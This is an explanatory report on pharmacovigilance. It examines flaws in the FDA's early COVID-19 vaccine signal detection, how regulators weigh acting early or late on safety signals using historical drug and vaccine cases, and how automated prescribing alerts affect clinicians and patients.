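The dispute became public in 2026. On 29 April, Republican Senator Ron Johnson held a hearing and released a staff report, whose official page is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Unmasked* (2026). On 16 September, the BMJ published an investigation alleging that US officials knew the monitoring was flawed and rebuffed the FDA doctor who had warned them. A 2023 email from the FDA's Narayan Nair supports the claim that they knew. Nair wrote that staff had known of the limitation "before and during the pandemic", as quoted in *PROBLEMATIC* (2026) by Coffee & Covid, a newsletter hostile to the vaccines.

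There is strong evidence that FDA used a calculation poorly suited to the data and kept it as its standard screen after an expert pointed out the problem early in the campaign. The documents are much weaker evidence that the masking concealed serious harms, or that officials wanted it to.

### How myocarditis came to light

Israel vaccinated its population early and almost entirely with Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine. On 1 March 2021, US officials were looking for someone who could discuss that vaccine with Israel, according to emails released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). The later sequence was:

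- **27 April:** CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told reporters "We have not seen a signal" and said that the agency had looked for one. By then, Israel and the US military had both raised myocarditis with a CDC safety committee, according to Independent Medical Alliance's *CDC/FDA Gave the All-Clear When They Knew It Wasn’t*, an advocacy group's summary of The BMJ's findings.
- **May:** US officials concluded that VAERS was signalling for inflammation of the heart or its lining at ages 16 to 24, as Rebel News' *FDA scientist that flagged 49 hidden COVID shot warning signs* recounts from the Senate report.
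- **Early June:** Israel's health ministry announced a probable link in young men, mainly after the second dose.
- **23 June:** CDC presented a likely association between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis to its vaccine advisers.
- **25 June:** FDA added a warning to the fact sheets for both mRNA vaccines.

The FDA's algorithm did not contribute to this finding. According to the Independent Medical Alliance, it never flagged myocarditis in the weekly reports that The BMJ examined. In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris agrees that the algorithm failed but points out that other analyses of VAERS and other safety systems, including the Vaccine Safety Datalink, identified the problem during 2021.

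Reading individual cases also helped detect a real harm. On 13 April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. The combination of brain clots and low platelets was so unusual that reviewers didn't need a high disproportionality score to take it seriously.

These successes show that US monitoring as a whole could still detect some harms. The faulty algorithm could still have caused others to be missed, since a less distinctive reaction would have been harder to recognise from a few cases. The lack of an alert from the algorithm was not evidence of safety, because it would have raised no alert whether or not a harm existed.

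It is unclear whether the adjusted method would have found myocarditis earlier. In late April, Szarfman wrote that the adjusted method identified cardiac events after the mRNA vaccines better than the old method, but she noted that those events were already in the news. Johnson's statement does not single out myocarditis among the 49 examples in the March analysis.

CDC's own method might have helped. As Wiseman told the Senate subcommittee, CDC's operating procedures required it to calculate proportional reporting ratios, while FDA used the shrinker. According to the Independent Medical Alliance, CDC did not run its analysis until 2022, when myocarditis, pericarditis, Bell's palsy and tinnitus met its criteria in 13 weekly reports in a row. By then, the myocarditis warning had been public for months and had probably prompted more reports, so the result cannot show what CDC would have found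 in spring 2021. The delay was still a serious lapse because it left the agencies without the second statistical check their procedures called for.

### Claims about motive

Johnson's report accuses officials of "purposely" ignoring signals. The strongest evidence is their own emails. On 7 May 2021, FDA official Craig Zinderman asked Szarfman to stop sending analyses. By the Independent Medical Alliance's account, he wanted a "standard, predictable, and road tested" method and worried that a change might affect confidence in vaccines. In September, Marks told the head of FDA's drug centre that Szarfman's work could "create erroneous conflicts that feed in to anti-vaccination rhetoric". According to the Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026), a CDC official wrote in 2022 that CDC might have asked FDA to stop sending its weekly results because of freedom-of-information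 requests.

The resistance also had ordinary causes. Szarfman worked in the drug centre, not the biologics centre responsible for vaccines, and VAERS had a backlog of reports. A fixed method also has value, because an agency that changes its calculation after seeing the data can choose the result it prefers. In April 2021, Zinderman suggested asking Szarfman to stop describing a vaccine safety colleague as her collaborator, but thought that asking her to stop sending results "would present a bigger problem". That remark could reflect respect for her findings or fear of how a refusal would look.

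The emails show that concern about public confidence influenced some decisions, but they don't establish that officials believed they were hiding a real harm. Even if they didn't believe this, concern about public confidence was a poor reason for their choice. FDA could have kept the old method as its official screen, run the new one beside it, and had people review the differences.

The released records are also a selection. Rebel News reports that Blumenthal, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called Johnson's evidence cherry-picked. In a letter to FDA's commissioner two weeks after the hearing, Blumenthal (2026) accused the current leadership of blocking studies that supported the safety of vaccines. The witness list was one-sided too. It named Wiseman, a researcher who had worked as an expert witness or consultant in cases about COVID-19 vaccines, a scientist from the anti-vaccine group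 Children's Health Defense, and a COVID-19 survivor. It included nobody who had run the monitoring.

### Claims about harm

The results Johnson calls newly detected "safety signals" were mostly statistical flags. DuMouchel himself was cautious about them. In a further analysis in April 2021, he selected 142 of about 5,000 pairs from organ classes in which side effects seemed plausible, and warned that these probably still included COVID-19 symptoms. He also wrote that the number of high scores surprised him.

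Some flags would have appeared even if the vaccines had been harmless. The first doses went largely to old people and nursing-home residents. If a million people with a 5% annual risk of death receive a harmless vaccine, about 960 will die within a week. The US emergency authorisations also required vaccination providers to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination whatever the suspected cause, and no equally broad rule applied to older vaccines. An adjusted score for "death" or "heart attack" could therefore be high because of who received the vaccines and what the rules required. Adjusting for age helps account for who was vaccinated, but not for the reporting rules.

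Johnson also treats the raw totals in VAERS, 837,595 reports and 17,619 deaths, as proof of significant harm, and argues that no sophisticated model was needed to see it. The totals cannot support that conclusion because they have no denominator or comparison group. The argument also weakens his case about masking, which matters only because raw counts are not enough to identify harm.

Health records offer a better test. One of the studies that the FDA withdrew examined 14 outcomes, including heart attacks and strokes, in people aged 65 and over who received the 2023–24 COVID-19 vaccines. It flagged one outcome, anaphylaxis after Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe*, an opinion article. The estimated excess was less than one case per million doses, and the flag disappeared after the researchers allowed for wrong diagnosis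 codes. The study is good evidence against a large increase in those outcomes, but it covered later versions of the vaccines and people older than those most affected by myocarditis.

Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, also objects to the BMJ's framing, arguing that the investigation amplifies an old anti-vaccine story. That is a fair concern about how people will use the article, but it doesn't answer the statistical criticism. Petousis-Harris's position fits the evidence best: she accepts the criticism of the method but not the claims of widespread injury.

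### Back-testing on known harms

Agencies can look for missed harms before a scandal forces them to, for example by back-testing a detector on the reports that existed before regulators recognised a harm. For the COVID-19 vaccines, researchers could rerun the old and adjusted methods on VAERS data week by week from January 2021. They would need to count every flag each method raised, because a method that flagged myocarditis in March along with 700 harmless vaccine-event pairs might have overwhelmed the reviewers.

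The back-test should use the codes and the decisions about duplicate reports as they stood at the time, since later corrections can make an old database look cleaner than it was. Reviewers should also judge the old flags without knowing which harms regulators later confirmed. Even a perfect back-test can include only harms that somebody eventually found.

### Planted test cases

Planted cases avoid this problem because the tester decides the true answer. An analyst copies the database, adds reports of an invented link between a product and an event, and checks whether the system flags it. Varying the number of reports shows how strong the link must be for the system to flag it. If FDA had planted a fivefold excess for a vaccine that accounted for half of the year's reports, the test would have revealed the ceiling of 2 before the campaign began.

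The same approach can test the whole chain from intake to review. An agency could submit realistic forms for invented patients in which one sentence contains the decisive fact, such as that the reaction returned when the patient restarted the drug. It could then check whether that fact is still present after extraction, coding, duplicate removal and triage. It would have to run the test in a separate copy of the system to keep the invented patients out of the public counts.

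A test needs more than a handful of planted harms. Even if the system finds all 60 planted harms, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. The result also applies only to the kinds of harm that the testers thought to invent, so a system that finds every planted rash could still miss a slow rise in heart attacks.

### Comparing countries

Countries differ in which products they use, who receives them and how well they record the results, so a harm that goes unseen in one country may be clear in another, as myocarditis was in Israel. An agency could routinely list the harms that other regulators have recognised but its own system did not flag, and investigate why. The reason might be masking, poor coding or that few patients in its country use the product.

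Comparing two countries' lists of known harms can also give a rough estimate of how many harms both missed. Suppose country X finds 40 harms, country Y finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Y has found half of X's harms. If Y is equally likely to find the harms X missed, its 30 are about half of the total, so there are about 60 harms in all. Together the countries have found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered.

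This calculation assumes that the two countries find harms independently, which they rarely do. Regulators share reports and read one another's warnings, so their lists overlap more than they otherwise would. Both also tend to find striking reactions more often than ordinary-looking ones. The calculation therefore probably underestimates the number of missed harms.

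## What happens when authorities act too early or too late?

An agency that finds a possible harm has to decide what to do while the evidence is incomplete. If it acts on a false signal, patients may lose a useful medicine or stop taking it out of fear, but if it delays when the signal is real, more people get hurt.

### How likely must a harm be before an agency acts?

Suppose that acting averts B harms if the signal is real and causes C harms if it is false. If p is the probability that the signal is real, acting averts pB harms on average and causes (1 − p)C. Acting is therefore better when:

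pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C)

Suppose acting on a signal averts 100 harms if the signal is real and causes 25 if it is false. Acting then averts more harm than it causes, on average, when the probability that the signal is real is above 25/125, or 20%. At a probability of 30%, acting averts 30 harms on average and causes 17.5. At 10%, it averts 10 and causes 22.5.

The threshold depends on the ratio of C to B. If patients can easily switch to another drug, C might be only 5, and the threshold falls to about 5%. For a vaccine in the middle of an epidemic, C might be 300, and the threshold rises to 75%. In the earlier AI filter example, a flag had a 7% chance of reflecting a real harm before filtering and a 42% chance if it passed the filter. An agency with a 20% threshold that trusted these figures would act only on flags that passed the filter.

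The formula treats the choice as final, but an agency can often act temporarily or wait for a study. Suppose acting prevents 10 harms a month if the signal is real and causes 2.5 a month if it is false, so the threshold is still 20%. Suppose also that the signal has a 30% chance of being real, the drug will be used for another 60 months, and a study will show whether the signal is real in five months.

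| Choice | Expected harms averted, minus harms caused |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the drug permanently now | 75 |
| Leave it on sale, then decide when the study is finished | 165 |
| Pause it now, then decide when the study is finished | 171 |

Permanent withdrawal gains 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 a month, or 75 over 60 months. Waiting gives up that gain for five months, but the agency then acts only if the harm is real, which is worth 0.3 × 10 × 55 = 165 over the remaining 55 months. Permanent withdrawal is therefore the worst of these choices, even though the probability of harm is above the threshold.

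The pause results in only about six fewer harms than waiting. That advantage could easily disappear if the pause left some patients too frightened to resume a drug they needed. The example also assumes that the study's result is correct and arrives on time.

Adding up harms also leaves out who suffers them. A vaccine may injure a healthy teenager while mostly protecting older people. It leaves out trust too. An agency can lose trust by raising false alarms or by appearing to hide a real harm, and people are then less likely to follow its later advice.

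### The British pill warning of 1995

On 18 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors about "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones desogestrel or gestodene. These pills carried about twice the older pills' risk of blood clots in the veins. Four studies that year had found the higher risk, according to *A Tale as Old as Time*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturers later disputed it, but a 2013 European Medicines Agency review again found a higher risk with these hormones than with the older ones.

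The risk of a clot was about twice as high on the newer pills as on the older ones, but still small. Users of the older pills had about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women, compared with 25 to 30 for users of the newer pills and about 60 per 100,000 pregnancies. But the news reached the public before many doctors had received the committee's letter, and the coverage stressed the doubling. Many women stopped taking the pill instead of switching to an older one. *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill* links the scare to more unintended pregnancies and abortions in Britain, Norway and New Zealand.

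In England and Wales, the number of abortions rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1996. Counting births as well, Ann Furedi calculated in 1999 that there were about 26,000 more conceptions in 1996 than in 1995. Abortions kept rising for several years, so the warning may not explain the whole increase.

About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills. If all of them had switched to an older pill, they would have avoided roughly 150 to 225 clots a year, of which perhaps two to five would have been fatal. The 26,000 extra conceptions would have caused about 16 clots. The warning may well have prevented more clots than it caused, but its main harm was thousands of unwanted pregnancies.

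The signal was real, so acting would have been the right choice under the formula. But C only covers harm from acting on a false signal, and here the harm came from how people learnt of a true one. The manufacturers blamed poor information and the media's failure to put the risk in context. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the numbers support this claim. A better message would have told women that the newer pills caused about one extra clot a year for every 7,000 to 10,000 users, and advised them to keep taking their pill until they could discuss switching.

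France had a similar scare in 2012. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* attributes 1,167 clots and nine premature deaths a year there to third- and fourth-generation pills. That was enough to justify steering women towards older pills. But pill use fell substantially, and *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France* reports that women mostly replaced the pill with condoms and other barrier or natural methods, which fail more often. Some chose implants or intrauterine devices, which are more reliable than the pill.

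### The rotavirus vaccine withdrawal of 1999

RotaShield went on sale in 1998 as the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In trials before approval, some infants had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. It occurred in five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

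By July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception, and CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October. Trudy Murphy and colleagues at CDC confirmed the risk in a 2001 study. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher three to 14 days after the first dose. Murphy's team estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, and later estimates were closer to one in 10,000.

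At that rate, vaccinating the roughly four million babies born in the US each year would have caused about 400 cases. Nearly all would have been treatable, though some infants would have needed surgery. Rotavirus sent more than 50,000 American children to hospital each year and killed perhaps 20 to 60, so even in the US the vaccine might have prevented more deaths than it caused. But good hospital care already prevented most rotavirus deaths, and parents might have lost confidence in other vaccines if healthy infants had kept needing surgery because of this one.

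In the poorest countries, rotavirus killed about one child in 300 before the age of five, or about 330 per 100,000. Among 100,000 children, a vaccine that prevented half of these deaths would have saved about 165 lives and caused about ten cases of intussusception. Even if every case had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

This calculation is uncertain because nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked in Africa or Asia. But health ministries did not want to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and the next rotavirus vaccines arrived only in the mid-2000s, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each. The American decision was defensible for American children, but it probably led to many deaths among children elsewhere.

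### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex in France as Mediator from 1976 to 2009. It was a treatment for overweight people with diabetes, and doctors also prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant withdrawn worldwide in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

French doctors reported a case of valve disease in a patient on benfluorex in 1999. Sales ended in Spain and Italy several years before they did in France. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, then collected more cases, and a study of insurance records found that diabetics who took the drug were about three times as likely to be hospitalized with valve disease as those who did not. The French agency suspended benfluorex in November 2009.

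Agnès Fournier and Mahmoud Zureik estimated in 2012 that the drug had caused about 3,100 hospital admissions and 1,300 deaths in France. Other estimates of deaths range from about 500 to 2,000. All of these figures are projections from samples of patients, and nobody has counted the deaths individually.

The French government's social affairs inspectorate concluded in 2011 that the agency could have withdrawn benfluorex in 1999. The threshold formula supports this view. Benfluorex offered little that other diabetes drugs did not, so C was small and a probability of harm of a few per cent would have justified withdrawal. The chemistry alone made harm more likely than that. As with rofecoxib, detecting the harm was only part of the problem. Servier shared the blame for the delay, and in 2021 a Paris court convicted the company of aggravated deception and manslaughter and fined the agency for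 failing to act.

### The Janssen vaccine pause of April 2021

On 13 April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Janssen vaccine after learning of six cases of a rare clotting disorder among recipients. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. The agencies wanted to look for more cases and warn doctors not to treat the disorder with heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it could make patients worse.

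Ten days later, they knew of 15 cases and three deaths among about eight million doses. They lifted the pause and added a warning. CDC estimated the benefits and harms for every million doses given:

| Group | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Cases of the clotting disorder caused |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 49 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 394 | 1 |

CDC also expected the Janssen vaccine to prevent 297 hospital admissions among the younger women. But they could take the Pfizer-BioNTech or Moderna vaccine instead, so the case for giving them Janssen's was much weaker. The agencies still kept the Janssen vaccine available to all adults. In May 2022, after nine confirmed deaths, FDA restricted it mainly to people who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

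Critics of the pause feared that it would discourage vaccination in general. In YouGov polling, the share of Americans who considered the Janssen vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, while opinions of the other vaccines held up much better. Daily US vaccinations peaked at about that time and then declined, but most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose, so the timing is weak evidence that the pause caused the decline. Defenders argued that people would trust the vaccines more if they saw officials respond quickly to six cases. The polling doesn't support that argument for Janssen's vaccine, but it can't show how much trust the agencies would have lost if the cases had come out later.

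The pause achieved its medical aims. It also did relatively little harm, because the Janssen vaccine made up a small share of US supply. In a country with no other vaccine, the same ten-day pause could have caused more deaths than it prevented.

### FDA's review of children's deaths

On 28 November 2025, Prasad (2025) wrote to FDA's vaccine staff that at least ten children had died "after and because of receiving COVID-19 vaccination". He based the claim in his email, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, on an initial analysis of 96 deaths reported to VAERS between 2021 and 2024. The completed analysis, dated 5 December, does not support his claim. Johnson (2026) released it in May 2026 with a letter to Kennedy.

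FDA's reviewers used the WHO-UMC categories and rated the deaths as follows:

| Link with the vaccine | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Unassessable | 27 |

The summary, the results and the table of individual cases all give two probable and five possible deaths. But the contents page lists six possible deaths, and an appendix heading lists eight. That heading is probably left over from a draft, since two probable and eight possible deaths add up to Prasad's figure of ten. In a later letter, Johnson (2026) wrote that officials had moved three deaths out of these categories by 5 December, and that the reason was still unclear.

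FDA medical officers, not an AI system, made these ratings, discussing each case until they reached a consensus. A paediatric cardiologist advised on the heart cases. The officers worked as a group to reduce differences between reviewers, but this means nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed if each had rated the cases alone.

One of the probable cases was a seven-year-old boy who fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died of heart inflammation. Tests found none of the viruses that commonly cause it. One of the possible cases was a 16-year-old boy who was found dead four days after his second dose. His heart was inflamed, but it also contained parvovirus B19, which can cause inflammation. Part of a coronary artery also ran through the heart muscle, an anomaly that doctors have linked to sudden death.

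A "possible" case may have another, equally likely explanation, so Prasad was wrong to count each one as a death caused by the vaccine. The categories don't correspond to exact probabilities, but if "equally likely" meant even odds, about two or three of the five deaths would be due to the vaccine, and nobody could say which. BioSpace added to the confusion by reporting seven "possibly" related deaths and two "probably" related ones, although the seven included the two.

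Prasad had a better argument when he wrote that deaths go unreported. The 27 unassessable cases could also include some that the vaccine caused, so seven is not an upper limit. He further claimed that reviewers gave the vaccine the benefit of the doubt. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article, argues the reverse, because reviewers kept five cases as "possible" despite other documented explanations. A second panel independently rating the same cases could help settle the disagreement.

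CIDRAP also compares the seven deaths with more than 138 million paediatric doses. Those doses were distributed for children under 12, but six of the seven children who died were aged 13 to 16. Children of that age receive the same product as adults, and FDA had no separate count of their doses. The comparison therefore makes the deaths look rarer and doesn't measure the risk in the age group where most of them occurred.

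The reviewers did find reason to change the product information for mRNA vaccines, which already warned of myocarditis but did not mention deaths from it. According to CIDRAP, they recommended adding the deaths for all mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, including in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. They did not compare benefits with harms or recommend changing who should receive the vaccines. In June 2026, Johnson was still asking whether officials had agreed to the label change. Prasad had announced a cause before the analysis was complete, but the label change, a modest measure with better support, still had no public outcome six months later.

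A further FDA review, dated 10 February 2026, covered 88 deaths in young adults. It rated three as possibly related to COVID-19 vaccines and none as probably or certainly related, according to Stieber (2026) in *FDA: 3 young women may have died from COVID-19 vaccines*. The reviewers again identified alternative explanations, such as viral infection.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

An agency that is unsure whether a harm is real can choose a measure that costs little if it turns out to be wrong.

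| Measure | How easily the agency can reverse it | Evidence it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | It can close the review, but people may remember only the suspicion | A credible signal of a serious harm |
| Letter to clinicians | It can send a correction, which some will miss | A few convincing cases, especially if doctors can prevent or treat the harm |
| Label change | Legally simple, but often slow | Reasonable evidence of a causal link |
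| Pause | It can resume use within days, but confidence may take longer to recover | A serious possible harm, and a good prospect of learning more soon |
| Withdrawal | Very difficult once production stops and patients switch | Strong evidence that harms outweigh benefits, or weaker evidence if good substitutes exist |

A public notice is unlikely to do harm only if people understand it. The FDA now publishes case reports in real time, so the public may see alarming cases before the agency has explained them. A notice is less likely to cause a scare like that of 1995 if it states the absolute risk, what patients should do and when more evidence will arrive.

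US rules require a label warning once there is reasonable evidence of a causal association, even if nobody has proved it. Fatal myocarditis is a good candidate for one because it is a more severe form of a known side effect. But old suspicions can stay on labels for years, as the US warning about suicidal thoughts did on some GLP-1 medicines.

Agencies can also restrict a product to certain patients or change how it is used. Prasad argued that officials could have responded to myocarditis by spacing vaccine doses further apart, making them smaller, or giving fewer of them to people who had already had COVID-19. Such measures can reduce harm in the group most at risk without taking the product from everyone else. They still need evidence, since a smaller dose may also protect less well.

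### Precaution or patience

Supporters of precaution point out that agencies usually learn of only a fraction of the harm. Each month of waiting exposes more people to a suspected risk that they haven't agreed to and may not know about. The manufacturer often has the best data and the strongest reason to play down the risk. If regulators wait for proof, patients bear the risk while the company keeps the revenue. This can go on for years, as it did with benfluorex. Patients may also have a right to know about a serious suspicion even if the agency expects it to be false, since some would choose another treatment.

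Precaution is most persuasive for products that people don't need. In 1965, Isabel Gal began investigating spina bifida in Surrey and came to suspect hormone pregnancy tests, drugs that women took to find out whether they were pregnant. Inman, a British drug safety official, privately agreed that the tests were "not essential" because non-invasive alternatives existed. By that reasoning, stopping their use would have done almost no harm, whether or not they caused birth defects, which is still disputed. But *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* also describes his fear that publicity would make women stop taking contraceptive pills, which contained similar hormones. Even when a product is unnecessary, a warning about it can do harm if it frightens people away from a useful one.

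People who favour waiting point out that most statistical flags are false. An agency that warned about every flag would frighten patients away from treatments that work, and the resulting strokes, infections or pregnancies would rarely appear in a safety database as harms of the warning. Early warnings can also make later comparisons misleading, because publicity prompts more reports and doctors stop giving the drug to high-risk patients. Withdrawing the drug may make a proper study impossible, because nobody is taking it any more. When a sound study could answer the question in five months, acting on weak evidence may instead leave the agency uncertain for years.

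Waiting is justified only while someone is collecting the missing evidence. PRAC kept questioning the manufacturers of GLP-1 medicines and reached a conclusion in nine months, but benfluorex was suspended ten years after the first French report of valve disease. An agency that decides to wait can guard against such delays by announcing a deadline for its decision and the result that would make it act sooner.

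## What happens when an automated alert reaches a clinician?

A safety finding usually reaches a doctor through a rule in the prescribing software. A regulator adds a warning to the product information, a company that sells drug databases turns the warning into a rule, and hospitals load the rule into their software. An alert then appears whenever a prescription matches the rule. The other source of alerts is a predictive model, which uses a patient's records to estimate that patient's risk of harm.

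Changing a single rule can greatly increase the number of alerts. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses software to check prescriptions against rules based on package inserts, clinical guidelines and other sources. On 15 April 2024, its pharmacists revised the dose rule for mometasone nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four mometasone prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022, according to Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. A mistake in the new rule could have produced thousands of false alerts.

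### Why a warning says little about one patient

Suppose that a hospital programs an alert about pelorine, the fictional migraine tablet, for patients who have had a kidney stone before. Going by the insurance study that compared pelorine with a similar drug, if 10,000 patients take pelorine for a year:

- 9,970 have no stone
- 14 have a stone that they would also have had on the other drug
- 16 have a stone because of pelorine

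Pelorine more than doubles the risk of a stone, but for an average patient that means a rise from 0.14% to 0.30% a year. Doctors would have to keep 625 patients off the drug for a year to prevent one stone.

A man who has already had a stone is at higher risk than the average patient. Suppose that people like him have 300 stones a year per 10,000 patients on the comparable drug. If pelorine multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, they would have about 643 on pelorine, or one extra stone a year for every 29 patients. If it instead adds 16 stones per 10,000 patients in every group, there would be one extra stone a year for every 625. The insurance study is weak evidence for either possibility because it excluded people who had a stone in the previous year.

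A predictive model could use more of his history, but it would still be predicting a rare event. If a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screened the 10,000 average users, it would raise an alert for 24 of the 30 who went on to have a stone and for 997 of those who did not, so about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

Rules in prescribing software are often cruder than either calculation. In 2013, *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* recommended checking a patient's kidney function or potassium before showing some interaction alerts. The companies that maintain drug databases replied that estimating the risk in the general population was already hard, and that rules for individual patients would be harder and more expensive.

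### Informing, interrupting, blocking and changing

The harm that a wrong alert can do depends on how much control it leaves the doctor.

| Type of alert | What happens when a doctor prescribes pelorine | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | A note about kidney stones appears beside the order | The doctor doesn't notice it |
| Interrupts | The doctor has to dismiss a pop-up or give a reason | The doctor dismisses it out of habit |
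| Blocks | The doctor cannot issue the prescription without changing it | A patient who needs the drug doesn't get it |
| Changes the order | The software cancels pelorine or lowers the dose by itself | Nobody notices that the treatment has changed |

The Shanghai hospital used the first three types. Doctors withheld 0.99% of the prescriptions that triggered a reminder, 54.2% of those with a warning that they had to act on or answer, and 96.9% of those with a mandatory block. The hospital did not assign these levels at random and may have reserved blocks for the clearest errors, so alert design may not explain the whole difference. Tang and colleagues measured whether doctors issued the prescription but did not measure whether patients were better off.

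Pharmacists could review warnings that a doctor disputed, but the software issued the prescription if they did not respond within 30 seconds. They reviewed only 1.1% of all flagged prescriptions.

According to *SimClinician* (2025), blocks disrupt clinical work and often lead to unsafe workarounds, which these percentages don't capture. The paper also reports that asking doctors to briefly justify an exception has reduced inappropriate prescribing.

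### Why clinicians override most alerts

Clinicians override most drug safety alerts, meaning they go ahead with the prescription anyway. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, puts the override rate for drug interaction alerts at 49–96%, with a median of 87%. The range comes from a 2006 review. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites 46–96% from more recent reviews, so there is little sign of improvement. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (September 2026) reports that studies repeatedly find override rates above 90% for allergy alerts in hospitals.

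A high override rate can be good or dangerous. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who dismisses the 90 that don't matter and acts on the 10 that do has an override rate of 90%. So does a doctor who dismisses nine out of ten alerts without reading them, but that doctor will, on average, act on only one of the 10 that matter.

The share of overrides that were appropriate is therefore more useful to know, but estimates ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies in a 2020 review by Poly and colleagues. Prescribers considered most of their overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but they were judging their own decisions. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists checked one system and found that most alerts were correct in content but many were irrelevant to the patient.

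Doctors sometimes have relevant information that a rule leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and 4% when the patient had not. If a patient took earlier doses without trouble, that is a reasonable argument for continuing, although the patient could still have a stomach bleed later.

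Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows. At one large American hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

In a British study, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the study relied partly on self-reports and covered a single point in time. Busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

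### The kidney injury alert trial

Prescribing alerts can reduce medication errors, but few randomised trials have tested whether alerts improve patients' health. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, seemed a good candidate for an alert. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, usually without symptoms, and doctors record fewer than half of the cases.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, The BMJ, 2021) reports a trial at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, four of them teaching hospitals. Between March 2018 and December 2019, software identified 6,030 adults whose blood creatinine, a waste product the kidneys normally remove, had risen enough to indicate kidney injury. It then randomly assigned each patient to an alert or to usual care.

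In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the patient's record. It had an option to add kidney injury to the list of diagnoses and a link to a set of low-risk tests. A clinician who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours. In the other group, the software recorded alerts but did not show them to anyone.

The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

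| Hospitals and outcome | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, main outcome | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Two non-teaching, main outcome | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12–1.98) |
| Two non-teaching, death | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
| Four teaching, death | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |

Overall, the alert did not help, though it changed care slightly. For example, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids within a day, compared with 34.8% in the other group.

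At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients in the alert group died, about 27 more than expected at the usual-care rate. The researchers suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but the data did not support this. They also could not explain the deaths by changes in medicines, consultations with kidney specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggested several explanations that the trial could not test. The alert might have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. Larger hospitals might also have had better systems for catching the resulting mistakes.

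Chance is a more plausible explanation than the researchers thought. They considered it unlikely because the p-value was 0.003 and adjusting for differences between the patients did not remove the effect. But they had planned to compare individual hospitals, and chose to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Two hospitals can be picked from six in 15 ways, so a striking pair is fairly easy to find afterwards. The four teaching hospitals also had about 27 fewer deaths in the alert group than the usual-care rate would predict, which cancels out the excess at the other two. The alert could have killed patients in one kind of hospital and saved as many in the other, but chance could also produce that pattern.

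Wilson and colleagues call it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. Yet they write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their subgroup result supports. The kidney specialists at NephJC (2021) concluded more cautiously that researchers should no longer take the safety of such alerts for granted. This matters because the trial enrolled patients without their consent on the assumption that an alert could hardly hurt them.

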